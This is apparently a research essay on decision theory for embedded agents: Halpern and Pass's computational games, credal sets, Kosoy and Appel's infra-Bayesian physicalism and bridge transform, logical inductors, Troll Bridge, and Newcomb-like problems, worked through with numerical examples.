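The theory can also explain behaviour that looks irrational. Suppose an agent has to guess a hidden bit for a prize of 1, using signals that are each right 70% of the time and cost 0.02 to read. If it decides in advance how many to read, five is the best number. Reading two more would raise its accuracy from about 83.7% to 87.4%, which is worth about 0.037, but would cost 0.04. The agent therefore ignores every signal after the fifth, and an observer might conclude that it gives too much weight to first impressions.

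Another of Halpern and Pass's examples gives some support to credal sets. An agent gains $1,000 for correctly saying whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gains $1 for passing. They say that many people would pass unless the number was simple. But if money is all that matters, guessing "prime" is worth 2,000p − 1,000 dollars when the probability that the number is prime is p, and guessing "composite" is worth the negative of that. Passing is best only when p is between 0.4995 and 0.5005. The effort of computing can't explain why people pass across a wider range of probabilities, because guessing requires almost no computation. An agent whose probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.6 would pass, because either guess has a lowest expected value of −$200. However, a dislike of risking $1,000 would explain the behaviour equally well without credal sets.

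The theory leaves out some of the computation an agent must do. Halpern and Pass assume that the agent knows how every program performs, and they don't count the computation needed to work out which is best. They consider this reasonable for agents with enough experience of the problem. An agent facing an unfamiliar problem would also have to compute its probabilities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out that we can't expect estimates made with limited resources to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

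The 2011 theory is also limited to single decisions. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) extends the approach to agents that act in stages. Such an agent might plan a long computation and discover partway through that it already knows enough to stop.

### Could computational limits determine the credal set?

Halpern and Pass end their 2011 paper by suggesting that an agent could start with a set of probability distributions, narrow it by computing, and choose by maximin. They leave this as future work and do not say which distributions the set should contain.

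A natural choice of credal set would be all the distributions that the agent can't distinguish from the truth. A brief search found no work that derives such a set from limits on computing time and uses it to make decisions. The closest paper it found, *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020), derives aversion to ambiguity from how complex a decision seems. But it measures complexity by the size of a partition, roughly the number of separate events the decision-maker has to consider, and not by running time.

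Cryptographers already have the definition that such a derivation would need. As *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) explains, two families of distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time test has more than a negligible difference in its chance of answering "1" on samples from each. *Modulus Computational Entropy* (2013) defines a similar relation between sets of distributions, for any chosen class of tests. Let μ be the true distribution, F a class of tests that each return a number from 0 to 1, and ε a tolerance. The set of distributions that these tests can't distinguish from the truth is

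$$K = \{P : |E_P[D] - E_\mu[D]| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } D \in F\}$$

This is a credal set. It is closed, it contains the truth, and any average of two members satisfies the same inequalities.

Suppose someone picks one of a million remote digits of π at random, and the agent bets on its parity for a prize of 1. Each possible outcome is a digit's position together with its parity. If the digits pass every test in F, then K also contains the distribution in which a fair coin decides each parity. Checking whether a fast rule for choosing between even and odd wins is also a fast test. If F includes that test, every distribution in K gives the rule a chance of winning within 2ε of 0.5. So for any rule the agent could follow, the credal set is almost equivalent to the single probability 0.5.

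The result changes once the agent learns which digit it is betting on. Changing the parity of one of the million digits moves the average result of any test by at most one millionth. With a tolerance of 0.001, K therefore contains distributions in which that digit is certainly even and others in which it is certainly odd. Applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in K gives the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the probability that the digit is even. This is another case of dilation, and the infra-Bayesian update would again let the agent keep its original betting rule.

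A larger tolerance could give an intermediate interval. For instance, an agent with time to compute only a hundred comparable digits could easily miss a bias of 0.1, so it might use the interval from 0.4 to 0.6. With ten thousand digits, the interval would shrink to about 0.49 to 0.51. These intervals describe how often a betting rule would win over many digits, but for one known digit the set still allows any probability.

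The agent can't construct K directly, because K is defined in terms of the true distribution, which the agent doesn't know. It could build the set around coin tosses instead, but that set contains the true distribution only if the digits pass every test in F. Nobody has proved that the digits of π do so when F contains every polynomial-time test.

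## Can an agent predict itself this way?

An agent's decision, like the 10^100th digit of π, is the output of a program. The program is the agent's own, and the agent may be uncertain about its output until it finishes running. Unlike a belief about the digit, the agent's belief about its decision can affect the outcome. Traditional models of rational action avoid this difficulty because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, they treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment.

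### The choice between 5 and 10

Suppose an agent that knows its own code can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". When it finds the first such proof, it takes the note with the higher payoff in the proved sentence.

Let S be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". S looks false, but in logic "if A, then B" counts as true whenever A is false. S is therefore true if the agent takes the 5. This allows a circular argument:

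1. Suppose the agent's search finds a proof of S.
2. The agent then takes the 5 and gets 5.
3. Because it does not take the 10, "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true by default, so S is true.
4. So if S is provable, S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system of axioms that proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S.

The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the 5, although it has not proved anything false. Vladimir Slepnev constructed an agent that takes the worse option this way, even though its axioms are sound. The outcome depends on the order in which the agent searches through proofs, since an agent that first found a proof that the 10 pays 10 would take the 10.

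An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. To evaluate the 10, it calculates its expected payoff given that it takes the 10, which requires dividing by the probability of taking it. If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, it has to divide by zero. A small positive probability makes the calculation possible but not necessarily right. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.999 to taking the 5 and getting 5, and 0.001 to taking the 10 and getting nothing. Its conditional expectations are then 5 and 0, so it takes the 5 and never sees evidence against its belief that taking the 10 would get it nothing.

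One remedy is the "chicken rule", which *Troll Bridge* describes in several versions. If the agent proves that it will not take an action, or gives the action probability zero, it takes that action immediately. An agent with sound axioms then cannot prove which note it will leave. A related remedy is to have the agent choose at random on rare occasions, so that it gathers evidence about both notes.

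According to *two issues with playing chicken with the universe*, the chicken rule doesn't block every spurious proof. Suppose a brain scan shows that the agent will imagine the number 5 before it chooses, and that it always imagines only the number it is about to choose. If it took the 10, it would have to imagine both numbers, which is a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent can prove that the 10 would be worthless if it took it. The rule doesn't apply yet, because the agent has proved what it will imagine, not what it will choose. However, one more step would prove that the agent doesn't take the 10, which would trigger the rule, so the objection also depends on which proof the agent finds first.

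### Should one's own choice have a probability?

In an online discussion of logical uncertainty, one participant suggested that probabilities might be the wrong tool for logical facts that an agent's decision-making partly controls, such as what its own program returns. The right probability for such a fact would depend on what the agent was going to do with it.

Let p be the probability that the agent assigns to taking the 10. A compliant agent takes the 10 if p is at least 0.5 and the 5 otherwise, so p = 0 and p = 1 are both accurate, and no evidence about its code favours either. No value of p is accurate for a contrary agent, because it is certain to take the 10 if p is below 0.5 and certain to take the 5 otherwise.

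Another participant replied that Savage's theory requires probabilities only for the things that determine the outcome. The agent can use the probability of each outcome given a strategy, and it doesn't need a probability for the strategy itself. The first participant objected that in Savage's proof an act is a function from states of the world to consequences, and a strategy that involves chance is not such a function. Moving the chance into an external die makes it one, but the theorem then guarantees only that the agent has some probabilities for the die, which may differ from the intended ones.

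Neither side needed a probability for the agent's choice in order to make the decision. That doesn't show that a set of distributions should replace it, since the agent could have no belief about its choice. Kosoy and Appel use a set because they want one object to describe both the agent's program and the world that depends on it.

### Ignorance over one's own policy

Kosoy and Appel put the agent's own program on the list R. For every history of observations, the list includes the computation of what the agent does next, so each computational universe in Γ specifies a complete policy.

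In the basic case, the agent's hypothesis combines total ignorance about its own policy with a rule that assigns each policy a credal set over what happens if the agent follows it. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes this ignorance as a representation of "free will". The hypothesis contains every distribution we can make by drawing a policy from any distribution and then drawing an outcome from a distribution in that policy's credal set. In the example of the two notes, it contains all distributions over two pairs, "take the 5 and get 5" and "take the 10 and get 10".

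A counterfactual is the part of the hypothesis that is consistent with a given policy. To evaluate a policy π, the agent ignores all the probability that a distribution gives to other policies, and then finds the worst case:

$$L(\pi) = \max_{P \in K}\ \sum_{\omega \text{ consistent with } \pi} P(\omega)\, \ell(\omega)$$

Here ℓ(ω) is the loss in state ω. Suppose the loss is 0.75 for getting 5 and 0.5 for getting 10. One distribution in the hypothesis puts all its probability on taking the 5, and another puts all of it on taking the 10, so each option has its full loss. The calculation goes wrong if the agent has a precise belief about its choice:

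| Belief about own choice | Loss for the 5 | Loss for the 10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ignorance | 0.75 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Takes the 10 with probability 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.45 | 5 |
| Certain to take the 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |

The missing probability counts as zero loss, so the less likely the agent thinks it is to choose an option, the better that option looks. An agent that is certain it will take the 10 regards the 5 as perfect, and takes the 5 instead. Kosoy calls this imaginary perfect outcome "Nirvana" and concludes that an agent needs Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour for counterfactuals to be meaningful.

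That conclusion partly depends on Kosoy and Appel's convention. An ordinary conditional expectation divides by the probability of each option, so an agent that gave the 10 a probability of 0.9 would still get the right losses, 0.75 and 0.5. The calculation would fail only if the agent were certain of its choice, because it would then divide by zero for the other option. But total ignorance makes every counterfactual well defined without division, so the agent does not need a chicken rule to keep itself uncertain.

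This approach can still produce wrong counterfactuals. Suppose the agent gives prior weight w to the hypothesis that the 10 is a worthless forgery, in which case taking it has a loss of 1. Taking the 10 then has an overall loss of 0.5 + 0.5w, so the agent prefers the 5 if w is above 0.5, and it may never learn that it was wrong. The mistake here comes from a bad prior, whereas in the proof-based version an agent could make it even if it knew every fact about the notes.

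Kosoy and Appel also had to decide how much of its own behaviour an agent should treat as under its control. They require the agent's program to match the chosen policy only on "real" histories, those on which the physical world runs the program and the agent's computer works properly. They call this definition tentative, and applying it requires a way to tell which programs the physical world is running. They don't require a match on every possible history because the agent would then have to treat the behaviour of copies of itself with false memories as under its control, and it can't learn unless it can trust its memory.

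### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel use the bridge transform to infer from a hypothesis which programs have run in the physical world and what they returned. The transform adds a set α to each pair of a computational universe and a physical state. This set contains the computational universes that the physical facts leave open. With one program that returns 0 or 1, there are three possible sets. If α is {0}, the program has run and returned 0, and if α is {1}, it has run and returned 1. If α is {0, 1}, the program has not run.

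If the world does not run the program, nothing physical can depend on the program's output. The transform tests this by arbitrarily changing the output in the cases where the program supposedly does not run. If the result no longer fits the hypothesis, the physical world must have depended on the output.

Suppose the program's output affects a physical bit, and the agent is totally ignorant of the output:

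| | Probability that the bit is 0 | Probability that the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output is 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Output is 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Let u(x) be the probability that the program does not run and the bit is x. If the output is 0, u(0) is at most 0.9. We must also be able to change the output to 1 in these cases, so u(0) is at most 0.3. By the same reasoning, u(1) is at most 0.1. The upper probability that the program does not run is therefore 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

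This equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.9 - 0.3| + |0.1 - 0.7|\big) = 0.6$$

Kosoy and Appel prove that the formula 1 − d holds for any program with two possible outputs, if the agent knows nothing about the output but knows the physical distribution that follows from each possible output. When the two distributions are identical, the program may not be running at all. When they do not overlap, one can read the output from the physical state, so the program is certainly running.

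A machine could produce these numbers by running the program with probability 0.6 and copying the output to the bit. Otherwise, it sets the bit without running the program, choosing 0 with probability 3/4. The bit is then 0 with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 if the program's output is 0, and with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 if the output is 1.

The program therefore runs with probability at least 0.6, and possibly 1, because the part of the machine that does not use the program might contain a tiny computer that runs it anyway. As *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* explains, one can always extend the model of the physical world to include another copy of a program. The upper probability that a program runs is therefore always 1, so only the upper probability that it does *not* run is informative.

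### Why precise beliefs break the transform

Suppose the bit is a fair coin that has nothing to do with the program. A sensible method should allow that the program isn't running. But if the agent is certain that the output is 0, the test fails, because changing the output to 1 in even a few cases would give a positive probability to something the hypothesis rules out. Under the transform, the program therefore counts as running, whatever the physical world is like. Kosoy gives the example of 2 + 2. We already know the result, so the universe always counts as running that calculation.

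A probability of 0.5 for each output causes the same problem. If the program did not run in some cases where its output is 0, we could change those outputs to 1. The probability of output 1 would then rise above 0.5, which the hypothesis does not allow.

An interval from 0.4 to 0.6 leaves a little room. Let w be the probability that the program does not run, and let r₀ and r₁ be the probabilities that it runs and returns 0 or 1. If we change all the outputs in the cases where it does not run to 1, the probability of 1 becomes w + r₁, which must be at most 0.6. If we change them all to 0, w + r₀ must be at most 0.6 too. Since w + r₀ + r₁ = 1, adding the two conditions gives w ≤ 0.2. The same calculation for any interval shows that w can be at most the width of the interval:

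| Probability that the output is 1 | Highest probability that the program does not run |
|---|---|
| 0 (certain) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 1 | 1 |

These figures count only distributions whose probabilities add up to 1. Kosoy and Appel also allow measures with smaller totals. With those included, the figure for a belief of exactly 0.5 rises to 0.5, and the figure for the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 rises to 0.6. Kosoy's claim that, under precise beliefs, all programs are running is therefore exact only when the output is certain, and she qualifies it with "more or less". But for an unrelated coin, the right answer is that the program may not be running at all, and only total ignorance allows that answer.

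The agent's own program is subject to the same test. If the agent had a precise belief about its policy, the test would count its program as running nearly everywhere, so the agent could not use the transform to locate itself. If it starts with total ignorance instead, the method gives the expected results in simple cases. Kosoy and Appel prove that in an ordinary environment with a clear boundary around the agent, the histories on which the agent's program runs are the ones that happen. Each policy also has the same loss as in the standard theory.

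In quantum mechanics the match is only approximate. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* models an agent that records its measurements on a memory tape. The upper probability that no copy of the agent experiences any history in a given set is close to 1 if the set is very unlikely under standard quantum theory, and close to 0 if it is very likely. But the exact numbers can differ from the standard ones, and the model sometimes includes several copies of the agent with different memories.

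### The cost of never ruling a program out

Under the transform, more programs could always be running than the evidence shows. If an agent that plans for the worst case wants some program not to run, its worst case includes that program running whatever the agent does, so it cannot act on that preference.

Kosoy illustrates this with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose its designer wants it to prefer not existing to being in the red room. To find the loss that actually guides its choices, we take the highest loss that could result if more programs were running:

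| Experiences that occur | Intended loss | Loss that guides choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Green room only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Red room only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The agent is now indifferent between the red room and not existing. Under the general rule, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, the loss must never increase when the universe runs more computations. The destruction of everything is then the worst possible outcome, and creating another world can never make things worse, however much suffering it contains. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself never makes the outcome worse.

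People have preferences that violate this principle, since they can imagine fates worse than death. Kosoy and Appel considered several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, because evolution did not require them to be. People might also give some probability to an afterlife, in which case they could rank death above the worst outcome without violating the principle. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that one should accept the consequences. Kosoy later called the conflict the strongest objection to the formalism.

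Kosoy has since devised a "conservative" bridge transform that removes the requirement. It starts from the possibilities in which as few programs run as the hypothesis allows, and adds only those needed for consistency. An agent can now be confident that a program is not running, so it can act to stop a harmful one from running.

This repair has its own drawback. Suppose the world has only one possible physical state and the agent is totally ignorant of a program's output. Under the conservative transform, the program is definitely not running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 0, the program is definitely running, although nothing physical has changed. A more precise hypothesis should only narrow the conclusions, as it does under the original transform, but here it reverses them. Kosoy and Appel had expected a similar repair to interfere with learning. Researchers have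 yet to prove regret bounds for physicalist agents, so it is unclear how much this matters.

### What logical inductors know about themselves

Logical inductors handle self-reference by predicting their own current prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these predictions eventually become accurate. For example, if today's price for a sentence is well inside the range from 0.3 to 0.4, then the inductor also gives a price close to 1 to the claim that today's price is in that range. Like other results about logical induction, this holds for long series of sentences and late enough days.

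Logical induction can also handle the contrary agent. An example is the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 0.5". If its price were clearly below 0.5, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it. If the price were clearly above 0.5, the sentence would be false and they would profit by selling it. The price therefore approaches 0.5. On any given day the sentence is still either true or false, but which one depends on a difference from 0.5 that is too small for traders to exploit. So the claim that no probability fits a self-defeating prediction is too strong, at least for a reasoner whose prices only need to resist exploitation.

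A logical inductor also trusts its future beliefs. Its price for a sentence today, conditional on its price next year being above 0.7, is at least about 0.7. Agents that rely on proof have trouble trusting their later selves in this way. By Löb's theorem, a consistent set of axioms cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent cannot verify that a later version of itself will prove only truths from the same axioms. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility can avoid this obstacle and keep their properties over time. An infra-Bayesian agent's later choices also agree with its earlier plan, but this is due to its update rule rather than to trust in its later self's beliefs.

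An agent that predicts itself accurately can still make bad decisions. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* adds a predictor to the choice between 5 and 10. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent and pays a large reward if it predicts that the agent will take the 5. The agent can look up this prediction before choosing, since it is one of its own beliefs, and the choice doesn't change the prediction. Taking the 10 therefore always looks better by 5, so the agent learns to take it nearly every time and misses the large reward.

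### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat devised a harder test for agents that reason about themselves. An agent can cross a bridge to gain 10 or stay and gain nothing. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", and the agent will then lose 10.

In one version, the agent gives probability 1 to everything its axioms prove. It follows the chicken rule, so it crosses if it has given crossing probability zero, and otherwise it crosses only if crossing has a higher expected payoff than staying. The troll punishes crossing under the chicken rule. Let B be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

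1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose I cross.
2. Because I believe whatever is provable, I expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
3. I can't have crossed for the higher payoff, so I must have crossed under the chicken rule.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge and I get −10.
5. So if B is provable, B is true, and by Löb's theorem B is provable.

The agent is now certain that crossing would set off the explosion, so it stays. It would stay even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit. Yet if it had crossed because it expected to gain, the troll would not have blown up the bridge. *Troll Bridge* also reports that a logical inductor that sometimes explores can cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it notices the proof and stops. The article omits the proof of this result.

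One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because the agent could cross only if its logic had failed. *Troll Bridge* replies by comparing the agent to a chess player, who has to work out the consequences of a move without assuming that only an insane player would make it. Otherwise the player might reject a good move for looking insane, when it looks insane only because the player always rejects it.

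An infra-Bayesian agent does not have to accept B because B has a proof, and it has no chicken rule for the troll to punish. If it assigns probability 0.9 to crossing being safe and 0.1 to the bridge exploding, crossing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so it crosses. An agent with a more pessimistic prior would stay out of ordinary caution. Demski says in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that the real puzzle is an agent that refuses to cross whatever its prior.

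Demski found it plausible that infra-Bayesian agents would handle Troll Bridge well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that fails on it. He objected that this doesn't explain how to reason correctly. He expects a highly capable agent to use logic internally even if its learning algorithm never mentions logic, and he wants to know how such an agent avoids the bad argument for staying. For example, an infra-Bayesian agent might learn from its computer that a proof checker is reliable. If it came to trust the checker on statements about itself, it might accept that argument again.

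Kosoy asked Demski for a case in which ignoring logic makes an infra-Bayesian agent fail, but he had none. She suggested studying Troll Bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, which can express statements about what is provable, but she did not know what the result would be. Her request is reasonable if the aim is an agent that earns reward, but it doesn't answer Demski's question of how an agent that trusts proofs should reason.

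Demski's own proposal also separates counterfactuals from ordinary inference. An agent's counterfactual estimate of what would happen if it crossed should match its conditional expectation in real situations, but need not in hypothetical ones. When the agent supposes that B is provable, its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual estimate can stay at 10. It would then cross for a good reason even in the hypothetical case, so the proof fails at its third step. Demski had not yet constructed a theory with this property.

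### Prediction or refusal?

An agent with total ignorance over its own policy doesn't predict what it will do. Its lower probability for taking the 10 is 0 and its upper probability is 1, even if a simple calculation would show that it will take the 10. The agent has to avoid making this prediction, because if it used the calculation to delete the universes in which it takes the 5, taking the 5 would have zero loss and the agent would switch to taking the 5.

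The refusal does no harm when the agent controls the choice. Suppose someone offers the agent a ticket that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent takes the 10. A totally ignorant agent would decline the same ticket on an unknown digit, but here it can adopt the policy "buy the ticket and take the 10", and the ticket wins in every universe consistent with that policy.

The refusal leads to poor decisions when the agent may not carry out its own plans. Suppose it can rent a computer for 50 to do a calculation worth 100, but it has abandoned nine of its last ten calculations. Under total ignorance, it values the policy "rent the computer and finish the calculation" at 100 − 50 = 50 and rents the computer. An agent that predicted itself from its record would expect 0.1 × 100 − 50 = −40 and decline. An infra-Bayesian agent could reach the same answer only by treating its unreliability as part of the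 environment, so that its hypotheses can assign probabilities to that unreliability.

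## What does it give for reasoning about other agents?

An agent that predicts another agent may have to predict itself, because the other agent may be predicting it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each player is a program that works out exactly what the other will show and then picks the winning side. The first program's choice would have to both match the second's and differ from it, which is impossible. If the programs try to predict each other by simulation, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

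Kosoy reaches a similar conclusion from the requirement that an agent's hypotheses take less computation than the agent itself. She explains on AXRP that a powerful agent can therefore include a weaker one among its hypotheses, but two agents usually can't each include the other.

### The grain-of-truth problem

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players who play the same game repeatedly. A player's prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability to the strategy the other player is using. If both priors contain one, the players learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

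The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of a player that doesn't know which strategy in the class it is facing. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, note the trivial solution of allowing each player only its strategy from one Nash equilibrium, but then the players have nothing to learn.

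*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gives a better example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. It considers a class of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. If a Bayesian player expects such an opponent, it cooperates until the opponent's defection seems close, and then defects first. This strategy is also in the class, so two such players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

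The example fails if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who has just defected might then want to cooperate, to find out whether the opponent is using tit-for-tat and will return to cooperation, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this. A Bayesian player usually needs more computing power than the strategies it considers, so adding its strategy to the class requires an even more powerful player.

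Incomplete hypotheses offer a way around the problem, because an agent can learn one regularity in an opponent's behaviour without a model of the opponent. How much this helps depends on the game.

### Matching pennies under total ignorance

Let the agent be the player who wants the coins to match, with a payoff of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It knows nothing about the opponent's program. If the agent shows heads with probability q and the opponent does so with probability p, the agent's lower expectation is

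$$\min_{0 \le p \le 1}\ \big[\,qp + (1-q)(1-p)\,\big] = \min(q,\ 1-q)$$

Always showing heads guarantees a payoff of only 0, since the opponent might always show tails. The best choice is q = 1/2, which guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2. This is the value of the game, because the opponent can hold the agent to 1/2 by randomising in the same way. Kosoy calls the general result for zero-sum games trivial, because a maximin agent already acts as though it had an opponent.

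The calculation assumes that the opponent's choice is independent of the agent's random bits. If the opponent can predict the bits, the credal set must include a distribution in which the coins never match, so the guarantee falls to 0 and randomising is no better than always showing heads. If the opponent can predict the bits in a tenth of the rounds, the guarantee is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Whether an opponent can predict an agent's bits may depend on what the opponent can compute. The agent could use the parity of successive digits of π, but it must be able to compute those digits in time to play, so an opponent with the same computer who knows where the agent started can compute them too. A pseudorandom generator with a secret starting value protects the agent better, as long as the opponent can't work out that value in time.

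Total ignorance also makes the agent miss opportunities. Suppose the opponent shows heads at least 60% of the time, and the agent gives this hypothesis prior weight w and total ignorance the rest. Showing heads is worth 0.6w and randomising 0.5, so in a single round the agent shows heads only if w is above 5/6. Over many rounds, it could try heads and return to randomising if it fell too far behind, as with the tickets on pseudorandom digits.

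### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Now let two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent's guaranteed payoffs depend on its hypothesis about the other program:

| Hypothesis | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Total ignorance | 0 | 1 |
| The other program outputs what mine does | 3 | 1 |

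Under total ignorance, the agent defects, which guarantees it a payoff of at least 1. Randomising doesn't help, because cooperating with probability q lowers the guarantee to 1 − q. Two agents that are totally ignorant of each other therefore both defect and get 1 each.

The second hypothesis is the set of all distributions over two outcomes, both programs cooperating and both defecting. To evaluate cooperation, the agent keeps only the outcome in which it cooperates, where it gets 3. It doesn't need to know how the other program works or what either program will do.

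The agent cooperates because the two choices are linked, not because it uses a set of distributions. A single distribution that gave mutual cooperation and mutual defection probability 1/2 each would also make the expected payoff 3 given cooperation and 1 given defection. The only difference with a set is that the agent doesn't have to assign a probability to its own cooperation. A Bayesian who treats the choices as independent always defects. If the other program cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is higher for every p.

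For two copies of the same deterministic program with the same input, the second hypothesis is true. For other programs, the agent has to find out whether it is true. Let w be the agent's prior weight on the second hypothesis, with the remaining weight on total ignorance. Cooperating once is worth 3w and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates only if w is above 1/3.

It takes far less confidence to try cooperation in a long game. Over 100 rounds, the agent could cooperate until the other program defects and defect from then on. This earns 300 if the second hypothesis is true and at least 99 in any case, while always defecting guarantees only 100 under both hypotheses. Trying cooperation is better if

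$$300w + 99(1-w) > 100$$

which holds for any w above 1/201, or about 0.5%. An agent that never tried would learn nothing useful, since a program that copies it and a program that always defects would look exactly alike.

The outcome therefore depends on which hypotheses the agent starts with and can test. In 2021, Kosoy expected that one could prove a general result for agents that aren't trying to cooperate, namely that infra-Bayesian agents converge to rationalizable strategies. These are best replies to some belief about opponents who also play rationalizable strategies. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the only such strategy, so this result would guarantee no more than total ignorance does.

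### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces Omega, a perfect predictor that uses an enormous computer to simulate the agent before the game starts. The agent can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a second box that holds $1,000. Omega put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. So agents that take one box leave with $1,000,000, and agents that take both leave with $1,000. But whatever the closed box holds, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. Causal decision theory, which evaluates a choice only by its effects, therefore recommends taking both.

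In Newcomb's problem, an infra-Bayesian agent can't have a complete model of Omega, the predictor, because Omega's simulation includes the agent. It can still hypothesize that Omega makes some prediction, while being totally ignorant of which one. On its own, this hypothesis leads the agent to take both boxes, because that guarantees $1,000, while taking only one box guarantees nothing.

Kosoy and Appel add the rule that the agent gets an infinite reward if its choice ever proves a prediction wrong:

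| Agent's choice | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A false prediction can no longer be the worst case, so the agent plans as if Omega were always right and takes one box. It never observes a false prediction, so its observations never contradict the rule. An agent that faces the problem repeatedly can therefore keep the hypothesis and learn to rely on it.

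The infinite reward looks like a hack, as Filan remarked to Kosoy. Kosoy and Appel found they could replace it with an empty credal set, which represents an impossible event. By convention the minimum over an empty set is infinite, so the agent makes the same decisions. They also considered a finite version, in which the agent gets the highest possible reward in every later round. This version fits better with learning theory but covers fewer problems.

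The device depends on maximin, because an agent that averaged over Omega's possible predictions would pursue the infinite reward instead of ignoring it. The device also fails if the agent can randomise freely. If it tossed a coin to choose between one box and both, any prediction would have a 1/2 chance of being wrong, so the coin toss would have an infinite lower expectation. Kosoy and Appel therefore consider only deterministic policies and treat any coin as part of the environment.

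In a discussion of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, one reader objected that the device just reproduces evidential decision theory, which evaluates each action by what the agent would expect after learning that it had taken that action. An evidential agent that assigns zero probability to false predictions also takes one box. Another participant agreed about Newcomb's problem but replied that the two theories differ on other problems.

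Counterfactual mugging is one such case. Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $1,000,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that would pay expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $499,950. But once the coin has landed heads, an evidential agent considers only the $100 loss and refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent pays, because its update keeps the expected payoff from tails as a constant that depends on its choice. If the agent pays, the constant is $500,000, because a prediction that it would refuse has failed and can't be the worst case. If it refuses, the constant is 0, because the worst case is that Omega predicted the refusal.

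The theory has trouble when Omega's prediction never gets tested. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether the $1,000,000 box is full before it chooses. Omega fills the box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone after seeing it full. Suppose the agent would do so, but Omega wrongly predicts that it would take both. Omega then leaves the box empty, so the agent can't prove the prediction wrong and gets no infinite reward. The worst case is therefore an empty box, whatever the agent's policy.

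The device works if Omega instead predicts what the agent would do on seeing the box empty. An agent that would take only the empty box refutes any prediction that it would take both, so the worst case is a full box.

The condition that separates these cases, which Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality, is that what happens can't depend on what the agent would choose in situations that have zero probability. A little noise is enough to satisfy it. If chance fills the box once in a thousand games regardless of the prediction, a wrong prediction has a positive probability of failing and giving the agent an infinite reward, so it can't be the worst case. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* treats the closed, transparent and noisy versions as problems that an agent faces repeatedly.

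Kosoy regards pseudocausality as a condition for a fair test, because one can always invent a problem that punishes a particular kind of agent. One reader of her articles with Appel took the failure more seriously, arguing that the theory identifies actions that do well across a probability distribution, when it should identify what logically makes a program succeed. Kosoy partly agreed, but answered that an agent's beliefs have to take a form the agent can learn.

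### Programs that read each other

Omega reads the agent's program, but the agent can't read Omega's. In a more symmetrical game, each player submits a program and each program receives the other as input. Kosoy described a version in her 2019 discussion with Demski. Both programs must display an answer at all times, and at every step the game ends with a small probability ε. The answers displayed when the game ends are the players' moves.

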